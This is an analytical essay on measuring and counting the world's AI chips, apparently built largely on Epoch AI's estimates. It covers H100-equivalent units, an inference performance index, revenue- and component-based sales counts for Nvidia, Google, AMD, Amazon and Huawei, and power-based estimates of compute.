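Even this simple division involves some judgement. Epoch AI rates every B200 and B300 as if it were part of a larger Nvidia system, where the chips run about 10% faster than they do on their own. A B200 sold separately should count as about 2.3.

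Huawei's chips are harder to convert because their published specifications conflict. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) found 16-bit ratings for the Ascend 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. The chip's 8-bit rate is twice its 16-bit rate, so it counts as 0.28 to 0.40 of an H100. The newer 910C has no published 8-bit rating, so they assumed the same doubling.

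### What the unit leaves out

The choice of 8-bit numbers favours some chips. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but Google's older TPU v4 handles both at the same speed. The TPU v4 therefore counts as 0.14 of an H100 at 8 bits and 0.28 at 16. A B200 can also do 9,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which the H100 has no circuits for, but a unit based on 8-bit speed leaves this out. US export rules partly avoid this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, so a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one.

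Memory matters more, at least for inference. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second and could do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A parameter stored in one byte needs only two operations per token, so with a single user the chip's arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

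Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip can read each parameter once for all of them. But each conversation takes up memory, so memory size limits how many users can share a chip. The H100 and H200 both count as one H100-equivalent, although their memory differs. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, while the H200 has 141 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes per second, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a guide by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

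Suppose a model's parameters fill 70 gigabytes and each conversation takes another gigabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it has room for the model and ten conversations. To produce the next token for all ten, it reads all 80 gigabytes, which takes 24 milliseconds, so it produces about 420 tokens per second. The table shows the same calculation for an H200 and for groups of eight chips that share one copy of the model.

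| Set-up | Conversations per chip | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 10 | 420 |
| One H200 | 71 | 2,400 |
| Eight H100s sharing a model | 71 | 3,000 |
| Eight H200s sharing a model | 132 | 4,500 |

An H200 produces almost six times as much as an H100 when each chip works alone, but only 1.5 times as much when they work in groups of eight. Each H100 produces seven times as much in a group as it does alone. These figures are upper limits because they ignore the time that grouped chips spend exchanging intermediate results. Faster links reduce that time and allow larger groups, so a data centre's wiring affects how much its chips can do.

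The rest of the system also affects how much a chip produces. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, on one server with eight B300s. They ran 512 coding sessions at once, with and without extra storage for text the server had already processed. The same chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens with the extra storage. Without it, 60% of the work of reading input was repetition. Although WEKA had an obvious interest in this result, the repeated work was real.

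Software can have a similar effect. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia says software changes cut the cost of producing each token by more than 60%. If the chips cost the same to run, they must have produced more than 2.5 times as many tokens.

The H100-equivalent works better for training, because peak speed overstates the work done by a roughly similar factor from one well-run system to another. Training processes a lot of text at once, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busier, and well-run training typically reaches 35 to 50% of a chip's peak speed in the number format it uses.

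### Epoch AI's index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a second unit, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their arithmetic speed, their memory and the links between chips. The reason is that inference performance can improve much more than raw speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

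The index estimates how much work a chip can do running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing software. Agents repeatedly reread a growing record of what they have done, so they need a lot of memory. The index models the same workload on every chip and weights memory and links by how much they help with it. A workload of short chatbot questions would weight them differently. The unit is one GB300, which is a B300 installed in a system with its own general-purpose processor.

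Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running agents but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. It also reports that B300s in racks that link 72 chips have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in servers that link eight, although the silicon is the same.

Li applies the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference, and Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

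For example, suppose a company has 1,000 H100s and buys 640 GB300s. Its 8-bit capacity grows 2.6-fold, from 1,000 to 2,600 H100-equivalents, while its capacity for running agents grows 17-fold, from 1,000 to 17,000. The world's capacity for running agents rose much less than 17-fold because many of the chips already in use were newer than the H100, and because buyers also bought chips less suited to agents than the GB300.

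The index uses modeled chip performance, but Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has measured something similar. Its AgentPerf test replays recorded sessions of coding agents and measures how many agents a system can run at once without becoming too slow. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a 41-fold difference. An H100 has less memory than an H200, so it would probably have run even fewer. Epoch AI's 25-fold gap therefore doesn't look exaggerated, though better tuning might have improved the H200's result.

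### When the ranking changes

Chips with the same rating can perform very differently, and their ranking can depend on the test setup. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* compares chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, using the best software SemiAnalysis had validated for each chip. The last two columns show how many tokens per second each chip produced when every user received 75 or 100 tokens per second.

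| Chip | H100-equivalents | Output at 75 per user | Output at 100 per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 2.54 | 91 | 57 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 255 | 117 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.53 | 247 | 193 |

AMD's chip ranks narrowly first in H100-equivalents but a distant last in both tests. The B200 and B300 perform about equally at the lower speed, but SemiAnalysis found the B300 64% ahead at the higher one. Some of AMD's deficit may come from its software, which could improve without any change to the chip.

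SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explains that chips produce fewer tokens in total when they serve each user faster, because they serve fewer users at once. In MLCommons benchmark results cited by Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens per second while handling 1,536 requests, but 804 tokens per second while handling five. Any figure for a chip's capacity in tokens therefore has to assume a response speed.

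### Finer units or a crude one

*The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI* proposes replacing the single unit with a separate model for each type of chip, which would track what limits its design, manufacturing and deployment. The paper points out that identical chips can have very different capabilities in different installations, and that new designs don't fit the usual measures. Groq's chips, for example, would add nothing to a count of high-bandwidth memory because they keep data on the processor itself, yet they can move 150 trillion bytes per second, compared with 8 trillion for a B200.

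*TEAS Bench* (2026), an announcement from EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, similarly describes a benchmark that replaces rankings with a "hardware suitability map" of cost, speed and accuracy. That is sensible for chip buyers, but a world total needs a number for every chip, including chips that outsiders can't test.

SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI in its benchmark, but none from Huawei and no Trainium chips, although Amazon had deployed an estimated 2 to 3 million Trainium2s by the end of 2025 (You et al.). Testing the missing chips with a public model might not be fair. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model trained on one chip may not run well on another without adjustment, and experienced users design their models around their hardware.

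More precise units also require more detailed sales data. Nvidia has never published separate counts of H100s and H200s, so Epoch AI combines them. To apply the index precisely, an analyst would also have to know how many B300s went into 72-chip racks and how many into eight-chip servers.

The H100-equivalent has two further advantages. It stays the same when software improves, whereas SemiAnalysis reruns its tests after software updates, so a total based on them could rise without anyone installing a chip. It also sets a ceiling that is useful for limits on training. However good the software, 100,000 H100-equivalents can do no more than 1.5 × 10^27 8-bit operations in 90 days. (Developers who trained in 4-bit numbers could exceed that on chips built for them.)

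The best solution is probably to publish the count of each chip model and let users convert it for their own purpose. Li's 4.6-fold and 2.6-fold growth figures show that this works, since both come from the same sales data. Analysts should avoid reporting only the converted total, because nobody could then recalculate it in a better unit.

### Error from the unit and error from the count

The B300 shows how the two kinds of uncertainty compare. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 940,000 of them through October 2025, and its 90% intervals for each quarter run from about 15% below the estimate to 18% above. The number of H100s they are worth depends far more on the conversion:

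| Basis of comparison | Number of H100s matched by 940,000 B300s |
|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed | 2.4 million |
| Running agents, in eight-chip servers | about 12 million |
| Running agents, in 72-chip racks | about 23 million |

In an estimate of how many 8-bit operations the world's chips could do at full speed, nearly all the uncertainty comes from counting the chips. Most chips have public specifications, and the dispute over the Ascend 910B affects only a small part of the total. When the estimate is of how many agents the chips could run, the choice of unit can change the answer tenfold for a single model of chip. It changes the world total less, because that total includes many older chips.

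For growth, the two sources of error are closer in size. Epoch AI earlier estimated that 8-bit capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, so the top was about 1.5 times the bottom. Switching from 8-bit speed to agents raised the latest year's growth from 2.6-fold to 4.6-fold, a factor of almost 1.8. Better sales data would narrow the interval but not close the gap between 2.6 and 4.6, because those figures measure different things.

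## How well can chip sales and component supply count the world's AI chips?

A common unit is only useful once somebody has counted the chips. Epoch AI counts them mainly by following the money. A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, and most of these companies trade on stock exchanges, so they have to publish their revenue every quarter. One line of arithmetic turns revenue into chips:

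chips sold = revenue from AI chips × one model's share of that revenue ÷ average price of that model

How reliable the estimate is depends on how much a company discloses about the three inputs. Nvidia publishes its revenue and gives strong hints about how that revenue divides between chip models. Huawei discloses none of the three.

### Nvidia

Nvidia reports its "compute" revenue, which covers AI chips and the servers it builds around them, separately from networking equipment. Epoch AI assumes that 1 to 5% of this revenue comes from software and cloud services. It divides the rest, which is hardware revenue, among chip models using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and takes prices from press reports and analysts.

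Compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. The simplified calculation below covers an average quarter of that year and leaves out the first sales of newer chips.

1. A quarter of $102.3 billion is $25.6 billion. Taking off 3% for software and cloud services leaves $24.8 billion.
2. The H20, a weaker chip made for China, brought in about 13% of that, or $3.2 billion. The H100 and H200 brought in the other $21.6 billion.
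3. An H20 cost about $12,200, so Nvidia sold about 264,000 of them.
4. An H100 or H200 cost about $28,200 on average, so Nvidia sold about 765,000 of those.

Epoch AI's full calculation gives 274,000 H20s and 791,000 other chips for July to September 2024. The H20s were about a quarter of the chips but only 5% of the computing power, because each counts as 0.15 of an H100.

Nobody outside Nvidia knows the inputs exactly, so Epoch AI gives each one a range, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2024. A program repeatedly picks a random value from every range and calculates the number of chips. The middle 90% of the results form the 90% interval, which is 676,000 to 930,000 for that quarter's H100s and H200s. Uncertainty about price causes much of the spread. In the simplified quarterly example, lowering the assumed price from $32,000 to $25,000 raises the count from 674,000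 to 863,000.

Average chip prices are hard to estimate because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete systems. Analysts' estimates for a rack of 72 B200 chips range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. That price includes networking, which Nvidia reports separately, and when other companies assemble the racks, they keep part of the money. Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, after widening a narrower range in a way it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

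If Epoch AI's chip prices are 10% too high, its count is about 9% too low every quarter, and adding up more quarters doesn't shrink that percentage error. In a hashrate estimate, by contrast, the error from miners' luck averages out over time.

### Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Huang said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation (mainly the B200 and B300) outside China through October of that year. Each Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon, which Huang counted separately, so his 6 million is 3 million chips by the usual count. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15% too few.

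The two errors partly cancel. Epoch AI's counts total about 10.7 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia's about 11.6 million, a difference of 7%.

The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI had already used Huang's figures to adjust its price assumptions. Epoch AI's *Changelog* says that in January 2026 the group found a bug that made the program use higher prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's apparent total, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions and ended up with almost the same count as before. That adjustment was reasonable, but it means Huang's figures can't serve as an independent check on the prices.

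The Blackwell figure is a fairer test because Epoch AI did not adjust its estimate to close the gap. Nvidia's figure of 3 million is 18% above the estimate, which is about how far the top of the 90% interval sits above the estimate for a typical quarter's B300 sales. The true gap may be wider, because the head of a listed company is more likely to round sales down than up. Epoch AI's estimate may be low because it assumed prices that were too high, or because Nvidia sold more of the cheaper Blackwell models than it assumed.

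Huang said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's accounts gives about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would mean 5 million chips, too many for rounding to explain the difference. The average price was probably closer to $30,000, unless a good part of the $126 billion came from servers and other products.

### Google and AMD

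Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that does the detailed engineering and has TSMC manufacture them. Google doesn't publish how many it buys, but its payments are part of Broadcom's revenue.

Broadcom's AI chip business took in $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year, and its executives have said that custom AI processors make up 65 to 70% of such revenue, or $8 to 8.5 billion. The main customers for these processors were Google and Meta. Meta paid Broadcom about $987 million, which it had to disclose because Broadcom's chief executive sits on its board. Google therefore spent roughly $7 to 7.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent around $12 billion in 2025.

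TPUs have no list price, so Epoch AI builds one up from the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, plus Broadcom's profit:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make. Google pays $10,000 if Broadcom keeps 50% of the sale price, and $14,300 if Broadcom keeps 65%. Epoch AI's median estimate of the price is $12,000, and outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

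The mix of models causes a different problem. The table shows what $1 billion would buy at Epoch AI's median prices.

| Model | Median price | Chips for $1 billion | H100-equivalents for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $2,700 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| TPU v5p | $6,000 | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| TPUv7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

Attributing the same spending to the v6e instead of the v5e triples the estimated computing power but cuts the estimated number of chips by a third. In January 2026, after hearing from experts, Epoch AI decided that Broadcom switches to new models faster than it had assumed. This change, together with slightly lower assumed profit margins, raised its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but its estimates of the number of chips and Google's spending by only 5% and 3%. Epoch AI could not have found the mistake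 in Broadcom's accounts, which don't separate TPU models.

It is also getting harder to estimate how Broadcom's AI chip revenue splits between customers. SemiAnalysis reports that Google has begun selling TPUs to other companies, including at least a million for Anthropic, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* says that Broadcom has started shipping a chip for OpenAI. According to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, Broadcom made $16.7 billion from AI chips in its third quarter of 2026, more than in all of its 2024 financial year. A small error in Google's estimated share of that revenue now changes the chip count by a large number.

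AMD's AI chip revenue is hard to estimate because the company reports AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single figure. AMD said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only narrow their share of AMD's data-centre revenue to 25 to 40%, or $0.8 to 1.3 billion. Uncertainty about prices makes the number of chips even harder to estimate.

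### The Amazon error

Amazon uses its Trainium chips in its own data centres and rents them out, so their number can't be worked out from sales revenue. A January 2026 estimate by You and colleagues started instead from two large sites that Amazon had built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, they put the number of Trainium2s at the sites at 1.3 million, and guessed that this was about half of all the Trainium2s in use. Their estimate of the total was 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

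On 5 February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2s had "landed". Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million in March. It had warned that its Amazon figures were its least certain, but it had also written in a database note that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million.

Most of the error came from guessing that the two sites held half of Amazon's chips. Epoch AI now thinks they had about 1.03 million chips running at the end of 2025, which would be 74% of Amazon's total. The sites gave a sound minimum but were a poor basis for estimating the total. Even a revised version of the same calculation gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

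| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

The Amazon error had little effect on the world total, since 1.1 million Trainium2s amount to about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or 4% of all H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. But it was a serious error for anyone interested in Amazon or Anthropic in particular.

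Another forecast was much more accurate. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley used Amazon's allotment of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year, a figure that You and colleagues thought looked too low. Epoch AI's corrected figure for 2025 is also 1.1 million. A single success may be luck, but this forecast from component supply, made most of a year in advance, came closer than an estimate from known sites made after the year had ended.

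### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei isn't publicly traded and doesn't publish chip sales, so Epoch AI chose among other people's estimates, which differed widely for 2025. The table converts these estimates to H100 equivalents, counting each Ascend 910B as 0.35 of an H100 and each newer 910C as 0.77, the rates implied by Epoch AI's figures.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100-equivalents |
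|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein, a research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Many of Huawei's processors came from TSMC and much of its memory from South Korea, so the department's count and other estimates could cover different chips. Epoch AI relied mostly on SemiAnalysis's work because it was the most detailed.

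Its 90% interval, 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, is probably too narrow, because it excludes two of the estimates it was meant to account for, the Commerce Department's and Bernstein's. Epoch AI warns in its database against taking its ranges for Huawei's chip numbers too literally.

Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are easier to count because the company is listed on a stock exchange. In its annual report, Cambricon reported making 127,673 chips in 2025 and selling 117,436. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, a number it estimated from the revenue they brought in, which left about 110,000 AI chips. Together these have the computing power of only about 29,000 H100s, but the count is probably more accurate than the one for Huawei, whose total computing power is nearly 20 times as large.

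### Counting the components

Morgan Stanley's approach works because so few companies make the parts. TSMC produces the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and joins them to their memory by its CoWoS packaging process. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory outside China. If analysts know how much memory the suppliers produced, they can calculate how many chips it was enough for:

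maximum number of chips = usable memory produced ÷ memory per chip

They can do the same with packaging and with wafers, the discs of silicon from which processors are cut. The supply of the scarcest component limits how many chips a designer can ship, even if the designer keeps its sales secret.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a database covering all three components for the four American designers in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI multiplies its chip estimates by the parts each chip needs, then compares the totals with analysts' estimates of what the suppliers made. If the estimated chips needed more packaging than TSMC had, the sales estimate would be too high. Epoch AI also hopes the data will help officials apply the US rule about diverting chips to China.

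The suppliers don't publish what each customer receives, so these supply figures are also estimates. But they come from different evidence, which makes a mistake about Nvidia's prices or Broadcom's margin easier to notice.

Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei relies on components much more heavily, because memory is what limits the company's production. It arrives at 1.5 million chips for 2026 by adding up four supplies of memory:

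| Chip | Source of its memory | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth memory made in China | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The total equals the number Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. But Epoch AI took half of it, the 750,000 figure for the 950PR, from a news report of Huawei's plans rather than from a count of scarce memory. The 950PR apparently uses a more common kind of memory, which Chinese factories make in large amounts. Since both reports describe Huawei's plans, they may well agree even if both are wrong about what it will produce.

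The other rows show where counting by components goes wrong. Before US restrictions took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. A count of the memory made in 2025 would have missed nearly all the memory in that year's Ascends. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which the method should work better for Huawei.

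Product mix matters as much here as it does for Google. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs made in 2026 each have 96 gigabytes of memory. Huawei also lists a version with 144 gigabytes. If it made only that version, the same Chinese memory would be enough for 160,000 chips instead of 240,000.

Yield, the share of chips that work, is often the best-kept secret. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so the chance that a piece of silicon has none follows the same mathematics as a gap between Bitcoin blocks:

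yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × area)

The Ascend 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 6.65 square centimetres each. If a factory averages one defect per 5 square centimetres, 26% of such pieces come out perfect. With one defect per 10 square centimetres, 51% do. An analyst who knew the exact number of wafers could still be wrong by a factor of two. For the Ascend 950, Huawei cut the area to about 4 square centimetres, which at the same defect rates would give yields of 45% and 67%. (Designers can also rescue some flawed pieces by switching off the damaged part.)

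Finally, components become chips only after a delay. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip. CXMT, China's main memory maker, was starting about 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. If the increase is steady, CXMT will start about 210,000 wafers in 2026. But the chips finished in 2026 will contain memory from only about 111,000 wafers, because many of the wafers started that year will still be in production when it ends.

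The study's main comparison holds despite these large uncertainties. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal 880,000 H100s, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. By this measure, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the intervals.

### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its Nvidia data ended in October 2025. The total through the end of that year is about 20 million.

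The group's growth rates imply a rough figure of 30 million for mid-2026. The stock tripled during 2025, so if it grew steadily, it was about 11.5 million in the middle of that year. According to Li, it then grew 2.6-fold over the next twelve months.

Nvidia had designed over 60% of the total when the database came out, and Google and Amazon had designed most of the rest. On current figures, Trainium2s make up about 5% of the 20 million and Huawei's chips about 4%. That leaves at most 30% or so for Google and AMD. Google's part is much larger than AMD's and has been growing quickly. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. These had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, and about a third of what Nvidia should ship in an average quarter of 2026.

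*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) gives the latest growth figures for the whole industry. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia was rapidly increasing production of the H100.

Epoch AI's earlier finding of a doubling every seven months described the total stock since 2022, including the surge of 2023. The nine-month figure measures something different, so the change from seven months to nine doesn't show that growth has recently slowed. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI says that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

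Estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of totals when the percentage error is constant. If Epoch AI undercounts Blackwells by 15% every quarter, its total is too low, but its estimate of their growth rate is still correct. An error that changes over time, such as a wrong date for the switch from one TPU to the next, does distort the growth rate.

### Chips that are retired, delayed or left out

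Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, but doing so wouldn't yet change it much. The chips in its database from before 2024 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If all of them had been retired by the end of 2025, subtracting them would have lowered the total of 20 million by 8%.

Retirement matters more when growth is slow. If sales grow by a constant factor each year, the share of all chips ever sold that are older than a given age is:

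share older than L years = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^L

With 2.5-fold annual growth, only 2.6% of the stock of chips is more than four years old. If growth fell to 30% a year and stayed there, that share would eventually reach 35%, and a count of sales would be a poor guide to how many chips are still in use.

Timing already causes larger errors. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock increases by about 8% a month, so analysts who count chips at different stages of production get different totals. Counting each chip when its memory wafer is started, five months before the chip is finished, would give a total 46% higher than counting only finished chips. The delay between sale and installation adds to the difference. Company statements can also be unclear about the stage. Amazon's "landed" could mean delivered or running, and its announcement came five weeks after the end of the year, so Epoch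 AI suggests allowing for an error of around 10%.

Epoch AI's count leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's, and those of start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch believes these chips provide less than 10% of the world's AI compute. The evidence for that limit is thin and rests partly on Epoch's sense that it would have heard of any other maker as big as AMD, but what is known about the missing firms supports it. Meta says it has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably old models much weaker than an H100. Intel missed a $500 million sales target in 2024 and later wrote off $361 million of unsold stock. If the missing share were a full 10%, the true total for the end of 2025 would be about 22 million instead of 20 million.

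### What companies choose to disclose

Counting from revenue has the advantage of including chips that later disappear. When a buyer resells Nvidia chips to a smuggler, Nvidia has already recorded the first sale, so the world total is still right even if nobody knows where the chips went.

But companies disclose only what the law requires and what executives want investors to hear. Securities rules require Nvidia to report its revenue, which auditors check, but not how many chips it sold. Huang's figures of 4 million and 6 million came from a presentation slide. Amazon published its figure of 1.4 million while telling investors how popular the chip was. A company whose chips were selling badly would have less reason to publish a number, so outsiders would find its sales harder to check.

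Companies can also start disclosing less. For 2022, Epoch AI had no separate figure for Nvidia's networking revenue, so it assumed that compute made up 75% of data-centre sales. If Nvidia stopped reporting compute and networking revenue separately, that uncertainty would return for the company that makes most of the world's AI compute. Component suppliers would then be the best remaining source, but TSMC and the memory makers publish even less about individual customers than Nvidia does about individual chips.

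## What do electricity use and satellite images add?

Purchased chips may not be installed yet, but running chips draw power, and nearly all of that power becomes heat that the building must remove. The equipment that supplies power and removes heat is large, often outdoors and usually requires a permit. Observing this equipment lets analysts estimate AI compute while relying less on what chipmakers tell investors. The difficulty is converting between watts and chips.

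### From chips to power

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), each H100's share of the power used by a standard eight-chip server is 1,275 watts. Network switches and other computing equipment add about 14%, which brings the IT power to roughly 1,450 watts per chip. Cooling and electrical losses raise the facility's total to 1.2 to 1.4 times the IT power, or 1,740 to 2,030 watts per chip, which is 2.5 to 2.9 times the H100's own maximum draw.

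Epoch AI applied this reasoning to all the AI chips sold through 2025. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their maximum rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other loads. The result was about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak electricity demand of New York State.

The multiplier of 2.5 is based on racks of 72 B200s. For those racks, the overheads that Epoch AI uses elsewhere give a multiplier of 2.1 to 2.4, depending on the building's efficiency. The world's stock includes both B200s and older chips, so 2.5 is a reasonable average, but any single figure is approximate. A multiplier of 2.1 would lower the total to 25 gigawatts, and 2.9 would raise it to 35.

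The 30 gigawatts is also what the chips would need if all of them were running at full load. If 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were operating at the end of 2025, they needed roughly 18 to 24 gigawatts of supply. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so actual consumption was probably between 11 and 19 gigawatts. This lower range is the one to use for calculating emissions, although grid planners have to provide for the full 18 to 24 gigawatts.

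### From power to chips

An analyst can estimate how many chips a site has by dividing its IT power by the IT power of one chip. This requires knowing which chips are there, just as estimating Bitcoin's electricity use requires knowing the mix of mining machines. The table shows how much computing capacity one megawatt of IT power supports. The figure for Huawei's chip is implied by a study of a single Huawei site.

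| Chip | IT power per chip (watts) | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 930 | 340 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | about 480 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,450 | 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 870 | 750 |
| Nvidia B200, in a 72-chip rack | 2,090 | 1,210 |

The best chip in the table provides about three and a half times as much compute per megawatt as the worst, so the largest known AI data centre by power is not the largest by compute. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which is filled with Trainium2s, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has newer Nvidia chips, has 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents.

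OpenAI has disclosed that its total capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the last figure into a number of chips as follows.

1. It allowed for rounding, since 1.9 gigawatts could mean anything from 1.85 to 1.95.
2. It gave a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that the figure included cooling and other facility loads. In the second case, the IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.
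3. It allowed for errors in OpenAI's own figure, with a slight lean towards the true number being higher. The median estimate of IT power was then 1,950 megawatts.
4. It assumed that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so chips from earlier years stay in the total.
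5. It divided the power assigned to each chip model by that model's IT power, and converted the resulting chips to H100-equivalents.

The result was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The chip mix affects this estimate more than the rounding does. At the rates in the table, 1,950 megawatts would power 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, and 2.4 million if every chip were a B200.

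One of Epoch AI's reasons for believing that OpenAI meant IT power is that the other reading gives a "surprisingly low" total of just over a million. That is a sensible use of background knowledge, but it means that an expectation about the answer helped to shape the answer. A separate estimate from money is useful for this reason. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used the two totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, and divided by the rental price of a chip:

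H100-equivalents = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100-equivalent hour × 8,760 hours)

For example, if OpenAI was spending $25 billion a year at $1.75 an hour for each H100-equivalent, it was renting 1.63 million of them. Epoch AI's full calculation gives 1.64 million, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

| Date | From power | From cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 | 506,000 |
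| End of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.64 million |

The two methods' estimates differ by only 6% for 2025 but by about 30% for 2024, so the close 2025 match is partly luck. Still, the power estimate depends on chip power and the spending estimate on rental prices, so an error in either input would affect only one estimate. Their agreement makes a total of only a million look unlikely.

### How much electricity AI uses

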